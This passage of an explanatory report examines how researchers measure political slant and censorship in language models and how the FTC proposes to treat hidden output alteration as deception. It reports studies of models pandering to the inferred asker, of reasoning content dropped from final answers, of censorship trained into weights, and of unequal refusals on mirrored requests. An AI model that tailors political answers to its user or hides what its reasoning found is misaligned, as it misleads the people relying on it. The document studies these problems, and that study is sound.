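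A model can also give favourable answers about China without any intervention by a Chinese developer. In a preregistered experiment, Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. They attribute this to state-controlled media in the training text. To show that post-training caused a slant, a tester therefore needs to know how much of it the model had before post-training.

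### Weights or filters?

DeepSeek-R1 still refuses some questions when people run its downloaded weights without the company's filters, so the filters can't be the only cause of its censorship.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the censorship that remains. They collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three non-Chinese models had not flagged as unsafe. In about 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. It refused to answer the rest.

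R1's censorship rate on these questions is necessarily 100%, because the team discarded every question that R1 answered properly. A second set of questions gives a fairer figure. The team had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of those topics.

The team also gave the original 10,030 questions to other DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built from the same pretrained model as R1, censored 13.4% of them. This suggests that much of R1's behaviour came from its own later training. But the team had selected questions on which R1 failed, which exaggerates the gap, because another model would tend to do better on those questions even if it censored just as often overall. V3 is also not an earlier version of R1.

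DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, including R1's outputs. These models censored at most 0.3% of the questions, so models can evidently learn to reason from R1 without learning to censor.

One of the team's experiments does isolate an intervention, by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and varying how many censored answers about Taiwan were added. With 30 added, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed roughly the same. No filter was involved, so a small amount of training data is enough to put this behaviour into the weights, though we can't infer that DeepSeek introduced censorship this way.

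In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API and compared its answers with its reasoning. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned an empty reply. The error message almost certainly came from a filter around the model, because the model had produced no text.

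In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning used words from the topic but its answer used none of them. Either the weights or something in DeepSeek's service could have caused that. None of the 20 ordinary control topics showed either pattern, but they weren't about China, so they can't rule out that the patterns occur with Chinese subjects in general, not just sensitive ones. Matching keywords is also crude, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the word "protest".

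To measure the filter's effect, a tester would send the same questions, with the same prompts and decoding rule, to DeepSeek's service and to the downloaded weights. The difference between the replies would be the effect of the service, provided it was running the same weights. None of these studies made this comparison. For models without downloadable weights, outsiders can't isolate a filter's effect unless the service reveals the filter through an error message or by deleting a reply on screen.

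### What outsiders can't test without earlier checkpoints

The more specific a claim about the cause, the more access it takes to test:

| Claimed cause | What to compare | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | The same model with and without the line | Use of the model and the exact text |
| A filter around the model | The company's service and the same weights run elsewhere | The finished weights |
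| Post-training as a whole | The pretrained model and the finished one | Both sets of weights |
| One stage of post-training | The checkpoints before and after that stage | Intermediate weights |
| The choice of pretraining text | Two models pretrained on different text | The data and the means to train again |

DeepSeek has released the pretrained model behind R1, so an outsider could state and test a claim about the effect of R1's post-training as a whole. For example, they could claim that post-training raised the share of reference facts the model contradicts by at least ten percentage points on Pan and Xu's 145 questions. They would have to put the questions to both models in several document formats, since a pretrained model's answers depend heavily on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. Even a clear result wouldn't show which stage of post-training caused the change or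 whether anyone intended it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5. They diverged on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, while a pair of Llama 2 models did not. The paper cautions that this comparison alone can't show that someone deliberately installed the behaviour.

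Their main method partly substitutes for a missing checkpoint by training a different public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts rarely touch on the hidden behaviour, the imitation doesn't learn it, and the two models then differ most on prompts related to it. For Qwen2.5, this method ranked prompts about censored subjects well above chance. An auditor can use it to find prompts to examine, but not to determine whether the answers are wrong or what the model would have output before it was altered. It also requires the suspect model's weights.

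Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints can't detect omissions that were already in the pretraining data. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have removed much of the discussion of protests from the Chinese-language internet. If the pretraining data contains no account of a protest, both the pretrained model and the finished model will leave it out, and the shift between them will be zero. The answer is still incomplete compared with the historical record, but finding the cause would require training another model on fuller text.

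Companies also withdraw old versions of closed models. Researchers can keep the replies they collected and show that a newer version answers the same questions differently, but they can't ask the old version new questions. A company could run outsiders' questions on its private checkpoints, but the outsiders would have to trust its records of which weights produced which reply. Such records can be incomplete, as Han's were.

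## What can serve as the standard on politically contested questions?

Two people could check the travel chatbot's answers against official sources because Australia has a definite capital. But if a customer asks whether Australia should raise its minimum wage, official sources settle only part of the answer.

### A question that mixes facts and values

Suppose economists expect a proposed minimum wage rise to give 1,000 workers an extra $2,000 a year each and cause 20 others to lose jobs that pay $25,000 a year. (The figures are invented.) Total pay would go up by $1.5 million a year. Two people can accept these estimates and still disagree about the proposal, because they differ on whether a modest gain for many justifies a heavy loss for a few.

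| What the chatbot tells the customer | What to check it against | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The rise would cost five jobs | The economists' estimate of 20 | Accuracy |
| The rise would certainly cost 20 jobs | The uncertainty in that estimate | Calibration |
| Australia should raise its minimum wage | No fact settles this | Somebody has to choose one |

Most political questions require people to add their values to the facts, as the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall told the Washington Post (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026).

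The split isn't perfect. A chatbot could describe the 1,000 pay rises at length and never mention the lost jobs. Every sentence would be true, but the customer would get a lopsided picture. For this reason, Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that telling a machine to "just present the facts" doesn't settle what it should do, since something has to determine which facts matter most. A tester could count how many facts from a reference list the chatbot omits, as researchers did for Chinese censorship, but supporters and opponents of the rise would probably write different lists.

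### The centre of a questionnaire

The simplest method is to give the model a political questionnaire and treat the middle of the scale as neutral. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined tests of this kind with other methods, including an analysis of how models write about politically aligned public figures. The results from all the methods leaned in the same direction. In the version the Manhattan Institute published, Rozado concludes that most conversational AI systems show left-leaning preferences to varying degrees, and that fairly cheap fine-tuning can move a model to the left, the right or the centre.

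Other researchers keep reproducing the lean. Its reference point is harder to identify, because a score of zero doesn't correspond to the middle of any particular public. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 the social score and one neither. The statements have hardly changed since 2001, although what counts as moderate has changed and differs between countries.

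The team gave the test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording and format. Most models scored on the libertarian left on average, but the language, the answer format and the phrasing of the instructions changed the scores significantly. The team also shuffled the answer options, so a model that picked among them at random would average exactly zero on both scales. A small model's score near the centre may therefore reflect moderate answers or a failure to understand the questions.

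The score also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center survey questions. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six leaned left. On 500 strongly partisan Pew questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%.

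A "progressive Democrat" asker moved the answers left by only about an eighth as much. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume an unidentified asker leans left. When asked to guess which answer such an asker wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. But a model that already answers like a Democrat on most questions has little room to move further left, which would produce some of the difference whatever the model assumed about the asker.

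Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the original lean is real. A model can lean left by default and also defer to whoever is asking. But a single score measures how the model answers one apparent asker, in this case seemingly a pollster or an academic.

Questionnaires also force a choice, which Rozado concedes is unlike ordinary use. This objection goes back at least to 2023, when Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, highlighted Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's finding that open-ended questions were far more likely to get unbiased answers.

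Two tests from the weeks around the 2026 US midterm elections show how much test conditions matter. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

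The results are compatible because a model can have a strong preference that almost never appears in its answers unless someone forbids hedging. Whether that counts as slant depends on whether the standard applies to the model's preferences or to the answers it gives people.

### The average opinion of a population

Using a real population as the standard gives the political centre a definite meaning. Suppose pollsters ask a public that is half Democrats and half Republicans whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and a tester asks a model the same question many times. All the figures in this example are invented.

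| | Support | Unsure | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Republicans | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Whole public | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Törnberg and Schimmel use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. With three ordered answers, we can calculate it by comparing running totals of the share giving each answer. The running totals are 0.60 and 0.90 for the model, and 0.45 and 0.65 for the public. The differences are 0.15 and 0.25, and dividing their sum by two (the number of steps on the scale) gives 0.20. The same calculation gives the model a distance of 0.05 from Democrats and 0.45 from Republicans.

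On 1,540 real Pew questions, the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to Democrats 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, this rose to between 75% and 82%. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) also report a "concerning misalignment" between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American.

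A chatbot that met this standard perfectly would support the rise in 45% of conversations and oppose it in 35%, so most users would get a one-sided answer chosen at random. If it always gave the answer in the middle of the scale instead, it would express a view that only 20% of the public holds.

The choice of population matters too. Schaul notes that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Those answers are slanted by the standard of American opinion, but they might be mainstream in a country that abolished the death penalty long ago.

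Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that used the positions of the parties in Sweden's parliament as the reference. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues and classified each text as positive, negative or neutral. Most of the models were often near the political middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

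This result seems to conflict with the American findings, but the tasks were very different. In the Swedish study, GPT was asked to write analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and it mostly produced neutral texts. A model can appear centrist because it takes moderate positions or because it rarely takes any, and comparing it with the parties doesn't easily show which is the case.

### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

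A tester can ask a chatbot for help with two opposing positions and compare the replies, which avoids having to decide where the political centre is. If the chatbot writes three careful paragraphs in favour of raising the minimum wage and three bullet points against, it has treated the two sides unequally.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses. A grader model checks whether the two replies to each pair are similarly helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal.

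On even-handedness, the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The ranking was different for acknowledging opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

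The scores are less reliable for comparing companies than they appear. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make a noticeable difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded everyone's answers, including its own. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader on a sample, the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement doesn't rule out a slant that both graders share. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models' apparent neutrality is relative to an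 ideological baseline that has shifted.

OpenAI scores each reply separately but applies a related principle, that the slant of a question shouldn't affect the objectivity of the answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One asks why the US is funding "racist border militarization", and its counterpart asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. GPT-5 thinking grades the replies for five faults:

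- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially those with a liberal slant rather than a conservative one.

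Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own. The scores are more useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI also wrote the standard, built the models and supplied the grader.

It estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

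### Training for consistency

Mirrored requests can also reveal differences in tone that nobody would notice in a single reply. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It criticised Christianity at length, with sections on abuse, colonialism and hypocrisy, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and carefully distinguished the religion from extremists and governments.

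The team compiled 50 such pairs of subjects, including socialism and capitalism, and Obama and Reagan, and calculated two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model compares the two replies using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, such as selective caveats. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how directly each reply does what the user asked. A model that hedges about everything can score well on Sentiment Consistency and badly on Helpfulness Consistency, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever it is told to can do the reverse.

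| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Helpfulness Consistency is the average of the judge's separate ratings of each reply, so despite its name it doesn't measure consistency directly. If an unhelpful reply counts as 0, a partly helpful one as 0.5 and a helpful one as 1, a model that helps only the left gets 50%, and so does a model that partly helps both sides.

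The training used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, the reward was a score for political balance multiplied by a score for helpfulness. Multiplying the scores rather than adding them meant that a perfectly balanced refusal earned no credit. On the other half, the reward was for helpfulness alone.

The improvement carried over to Anthropic's pairs of requests, which use very different wording. The trained model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% on the same test. Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, although Anthropic had scored its predecessor, Grok 4, at 96%. The two teams may have configured the models differently, so the drop may not be entirely due to the model.

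Instructions were less effective than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published text on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount.

The training, however, brings back the problem of defining the centre. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. If Gemini's right-leaning answers are caricatures, the midpoint shifts with them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't tested examples written by people.

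Equal treatment also assumes that the two subjects deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan have different records, and an accurate critic might find more to say about one of them. The assumption is weakest when a factual dispute has become political. A chatbot that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people, even though it treated both sides equally.

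### Slant that users perceive

Researchers can ask the people who read the answers, rather than a model, to judge them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) presents 180,126 evaluations in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judged their partisan slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

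According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Members of both parties perceived this slant, so the result does not only reflect Republicans disliking the answers. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

The measured slant still depends on who rates the answer. Suppose Democrats rate an answer at −0.1 on a scale where −1 is fully left-leaning, and Republicans rate it at −0.5. The same answer averages −0.3 if the two groups are equal in size, and −0.2 if three-quarters of the raters are Democrats. Readers may also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. If an accurate answer includes job losses among the effects of a minimum wage rise, supporters of the rise may see the answer as right-leaning.

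Schaul used the same 30 questions but replaced the readers' judgement with a simpler measure: whether an answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

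But the system prompt limited every answer to 30 words, which leaves little space for two sides of an argument. A replication posted online, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed the restrictions one after another. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
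| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded, for example, a question about whether the US should conquer new territory for its resources. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the measurement depend on a judgement about which views deserve an answer.

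Mentioning both sides doesn't make an answer neutral either. When AI judges rescored the last set of GPT-5.5's answers more strictly, 72.6% still showed at least some preference for the left, usually while giving right-leaning arguments proper consideration. The Post's figure was a poor estimate of how often people get one-sided answers, but the replication still found a lean to the left.

Users' perceptions of fairness are also an unreliable standard when a chatbot adapts to each user. *AI Pandering*, a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association, describes conversations between chatbots and AI-simulated users with various political views. In 60% to 90% of them, the chatbot moved toward the user's starting position. A user who hears their own opinions back may well rate the conversation as fair, so high ratings from all sides could mean either that the chatbot is neutral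 or that it agrees with everyone.

In ordinary use, the effect may be small. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, 160 people asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Judges who didn't know which setting had been used rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Answers with and without memory differed by only about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers without memory did. These results are preliminary, but the repeated questions show how much answers vary when the setting stays the same, and a claim about a shift needs that comparison.

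### The greatest approval all sides give at once

Stray also starts from people's judgements, but asks people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include others, rather than how slanted it is. The best answer has equal approval from all sides, at the highest level possible. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval* and models it on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which the participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly.

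Suppose a tester surveys supporters and opponents of a minimum wage rise about three answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the rise | 85% | 20% |
| Gives one sentence to each side | 50% | 50% |
| Explains both sides in detail | 70% | 60% |

The one-sided answer loses because most opponents reject it. If approval has to be exactly equal, the tester must choose the answer with one sentence for each side, even though more people on both sides approve of the detailed one. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. If this means maximising approval on the less satisfied side, the tester would choose the detailed answer, which 60% of that side approve of. This rule seems better, at least when the gap in approval between the sides is small.

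Stray's proposal avoids a serious problem with training a chatbot never to change anyone's political views. Such a chatbot would learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, to avoid persuading anyone. Under maximum equal approval, an answer can persuade people as long as each side thinks it got a fair hearing.

Someone still has to decide which sides to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Stray would normally leave out the case for a flat Earth but would include it for a user who believes the Earth is flat. An organised group could also get its position included by making it look more popular than it is.

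On the most bitter disputes, even the best answer might get very low approval. Stray suggests the maximum could be 20% on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, because partisans tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as hostile to them. At that level, small differences in how people interpret the survey question could determine which answer wins.

Surveying people about every possible answer is impractical, so Stray suggests training a model to predict their approval. That model could make the same kinds of mistakes as the reward models that overvalue lists and jargon. Approval also can't replace fact-checking, because supporters and opponents might both approve of an answer that presents their arguments generously but gets the number of lost jobs wrong.

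### Approximating neutrality

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues, argues that true political neutrality is impossible because what looks neutral to one person looks biased to another, and a moderate position is still a political position. Developers also make many choices about data and behaviour that can introduce a slant. But neutrality can be a matter of degree, so the brief recommends approximating it. It groups eight techniques for doing so by whether they apply to a single output, a whole system, or the wider ecosystem of AI systems.

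The argument is persuasive that there is no neutrality everyone would recognise, but it leaves "approximation" unclear, because we can't measure how close something is to a point that doesn't exist. The word makes sense only relative to a particular standard. For example, raising a model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% brings it closer to treating mirrored requests equally, but not necessarily closer to average opinion or to answers that both sides approve.

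### Preferring a side and judging evidence fairly

All these measures can count a model as slanted for following the evidence. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock try to deal with this in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a research proposal with a 2026 update. They separate *viewpoint preference* (VP), a model's tendency to favour one side, from *epistemic integrity* (EI), which covers accurate recall, calibrated forecasts and fair assessment of evidence. They then define

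ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.8 has a bias of 0.12. If its integrity fell to 0.3, the same preference would give a bias of 0.42. A model with perfect integrity has no bias, however strongly it favours one side.

This works well when the evidence favours one side, but badly for the evaluative part of the minimum wage question. A chatbot could accurately report the 1,000 pay rises and the 20 lost jobs, then tell every user to support raising the minimum wage, and the formula would give it a bias of zero. Opponents who accept the same figures would reasonably disagree.

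The more useful part of the proposal is the *turnabout test*, which presents the same evidence with the political cues reversed. For example, a tester could describe the methods of a minimum-wage study and vary only whether it found job losses. If a model rates the methods as weak for one result but not the other, it is applying a double standard, which the tester can detect without knowing how raising the minimum wage affects jobs. Conflict with earlier research can still be a good reason to doubt a result, so the tester should ask the model to judge the quality of the methods, not the result.

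Rozado's 2026 update reports turnabout tests on thirty models. In some tests, the models assessed largely non-political work, such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, and only the political identity of the associated person changed. The models modestly favoured left-leaning people on average, and the more capable ones did so less. In other tests, politics was part of the material, as in news articles and data on the effects of policies. The lean to the left was larger in these tests, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement. Instructions to be rigorous or to ignore political cues reduced the double standard but didn't eliminate it.

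Rozado plans to give people the same tasks, since it isn't yet known whether the models are more or less consistent than humans. But comparing two versions of a model is a more direct way to test a claim of distortion. If a new system prompt makes a chatbot rate an otherwise identical minimum wage study as weaker when it finds job losses, the prompt has distorted the chatbot's judgement of evidence, even if people have the same double standard.

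## Can the law protect "truthful outputs" from alteration?

A researcher measuring slant can pick any standard that suits the question, but a regulator who wants to penalise a company needs one the law recognises. The US government has looked for such a standard in consumer protection law, which compares a product with what the seller led buyers to expect. That comparison doesn't require an unaltered output, although the government has often written as if one existed.

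### From government purchasing to consumer protection

The policy began in July 2025 with the government's own purchases, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt. The three groups concede that the order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose what speech it buys and adopts.

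The government needed a different legal basis for products it doesn't buy, and Congress had declined to provide one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, tried to use existing law instead. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides, or *preempts*, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

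The White House singled out Colorado, alleging that its AI law made companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. The law required measures against algorithmic discrimination, but Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, notes that it didn't expressly require companies to embed bias.

Colorado changed its law before the FTC responded. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that xAI sued over the original version on 9 April 2026 and that the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. Three days later, a federal court blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing it while the case continued. On 14 May, Colorado enacted a replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. It sets disclosure rules and consumer rights for automated decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty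 adds that the new version uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for bias in housing, employment, lending and other critical decisions.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to publish its proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have published a final version. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, but creates no new duties.

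### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It must also be *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides about the product. The FTC applies this test to AI in five steps:

1. Companies tell the public that their systems try to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. They do this through slogans, such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion", and through the basic appeal of the product.
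2. Users therefore expect truthful answers. In a passage that TechFreedom (2026) quotes, the FTC calls truth and accuracy "in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems".
3. Users also rely on the answers. The FTC cites a Forbes column reporting that more than 90% of users don't check them.
4. A company that steers its system toward an aim users wouldn't expect, and away from what they asked for, is therefore likely to deceive them unless it discloses the aim. Its motive makes no difference, whether that is profit, a wish to shape public opinion or compliance with a state law.
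5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so the federal law overrides it to the extent of the conflict.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to give distorted answers to factual questions, to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

The proposal exempts hallucinations as technical limits, but the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) points out that a company could still deceive people by claiming that its system makes fewer mistakes than it does. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures and the blocking of content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. And it accepts that systems normally balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity and clarity, often in ways that users expect.

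The line between a technical limit and a design decision is less clear than the exemption for hallucinations suggests. ZwillGen points out that developers have to decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. A company that trains its model to guess because guessing raises benchmark scores has made a design decision that produces more false answers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warns that companies may become able to prevent hallucinations as the technology improves, so any that remain would reflect the companies' choices.

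A company can avoid liability through disclosure. According to the FTC, the company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the more a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

Suppose the travel company that told its chatbot to promote Sydney puts a notice above every conversation disclosing that Sydney hotels pay for promotion. Customers would then have reason to expect biased hotel recommendations, but not the false statement that Sydney is Australia's capital. The notice might therefore excuse the bias but not the false statement, even though both result from the same instruction.

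### Does deception require an unaltered output?

The critics' point that no unaltered output exists is also an objection to the FTC's legal theory. ZwillGen argues that developers work toward accuracy and neutrality as targets, so it makes little sense to accuse them of suppressing either. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that accuracy is easy to define for a medical classifier with labelled examples, but they compare a chatbot to a search engine, whose algorithm can't be called accurate. The state attorneys general add that companies keep recalibrating their models after release. Base models also repeat popular errors, which supports the objection.

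The FTC has a good reply, however, because deception law doesn't require a natural output. Suppose a publisher advertises a hotel guide as independent but secretly sells the top places in its rankings. The publisher has deceived its readers because it made the guide in a way that contradicts the advertisement, even though hotels have no natural ranking and editors shape every published ranking.

Similarly, to bring a case against the travel company, the FTC would need to show what the company led customers to expect, what it instructed the chatbot to do, and that the difference mattered to customers. Comparing the chatbot's answers with and without the instruction would help show that the instruction had an effect, but neither version would need to be the original.

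Moriarty reads the proposal similarly. Its legal analysis concerns claims about AI models rather than the models' output, although some of its language suggests that the FTC intends to sue companies whose models express liberal views. On this reading, a company is free to build a chatbot with a liberal agenda as long as it doesn't state or imply that the chatbot has none.

The FTC doesn't apply this reading consistently. Its test, as ZwillGen quotes it, is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". Judging an output as worse requires a standard. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expects the industry to argue that the FTC hasn't clearly defined terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output".

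ZwillGen gives the example of a developer who trains a model to be less sycophantic, which might be overriding users' objectives or preventing inaccuracy. The training clearly improves the answer when a user is wrong about the capital of Australia. But if the user wants to hear that they were right in an argument with their spouse, there is no factual reference for judging whether a more balanced reply is better or worse.

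In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) sensibly proposes that the FTC act only on verifiable claims and omissions, such as those about whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was supposed to avoid. The FTC would not treat the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice as true or false.

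Even with this limit, the law would protect customers from being misled about the product, rather than protect accuracy. xAI has advertised Grok as giving "unfiltered answers". If it secretly added a filter that removed false claims, Grok would become more accurate, but the advertisement would become false. A company that openly sold a partisan chatbot could slant every political answer without misleading its customers. The law would therefore do little for people who worry about the effect of slanted chatbots on elections, because it would permit any slant the company discloses.

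### What did the companies promise?

This defence of the FTC's theory works only if the company made a promise. Few AI companies have explicitly said that their models have no hidden political aims, so the FTC relies on an implied claim that it attributes to the whole industry.

Moriarty doubts that the law allows this, and cites *International Harvester*, an earlier FTC case about tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The Commission rejected this argument because treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits". It found the company's silence *unfair* instead, a finding that requires evidence of substantial injury. The current proposal takes no position on unfairness, so it has to rely on something close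 to the argument the Commission rejected.

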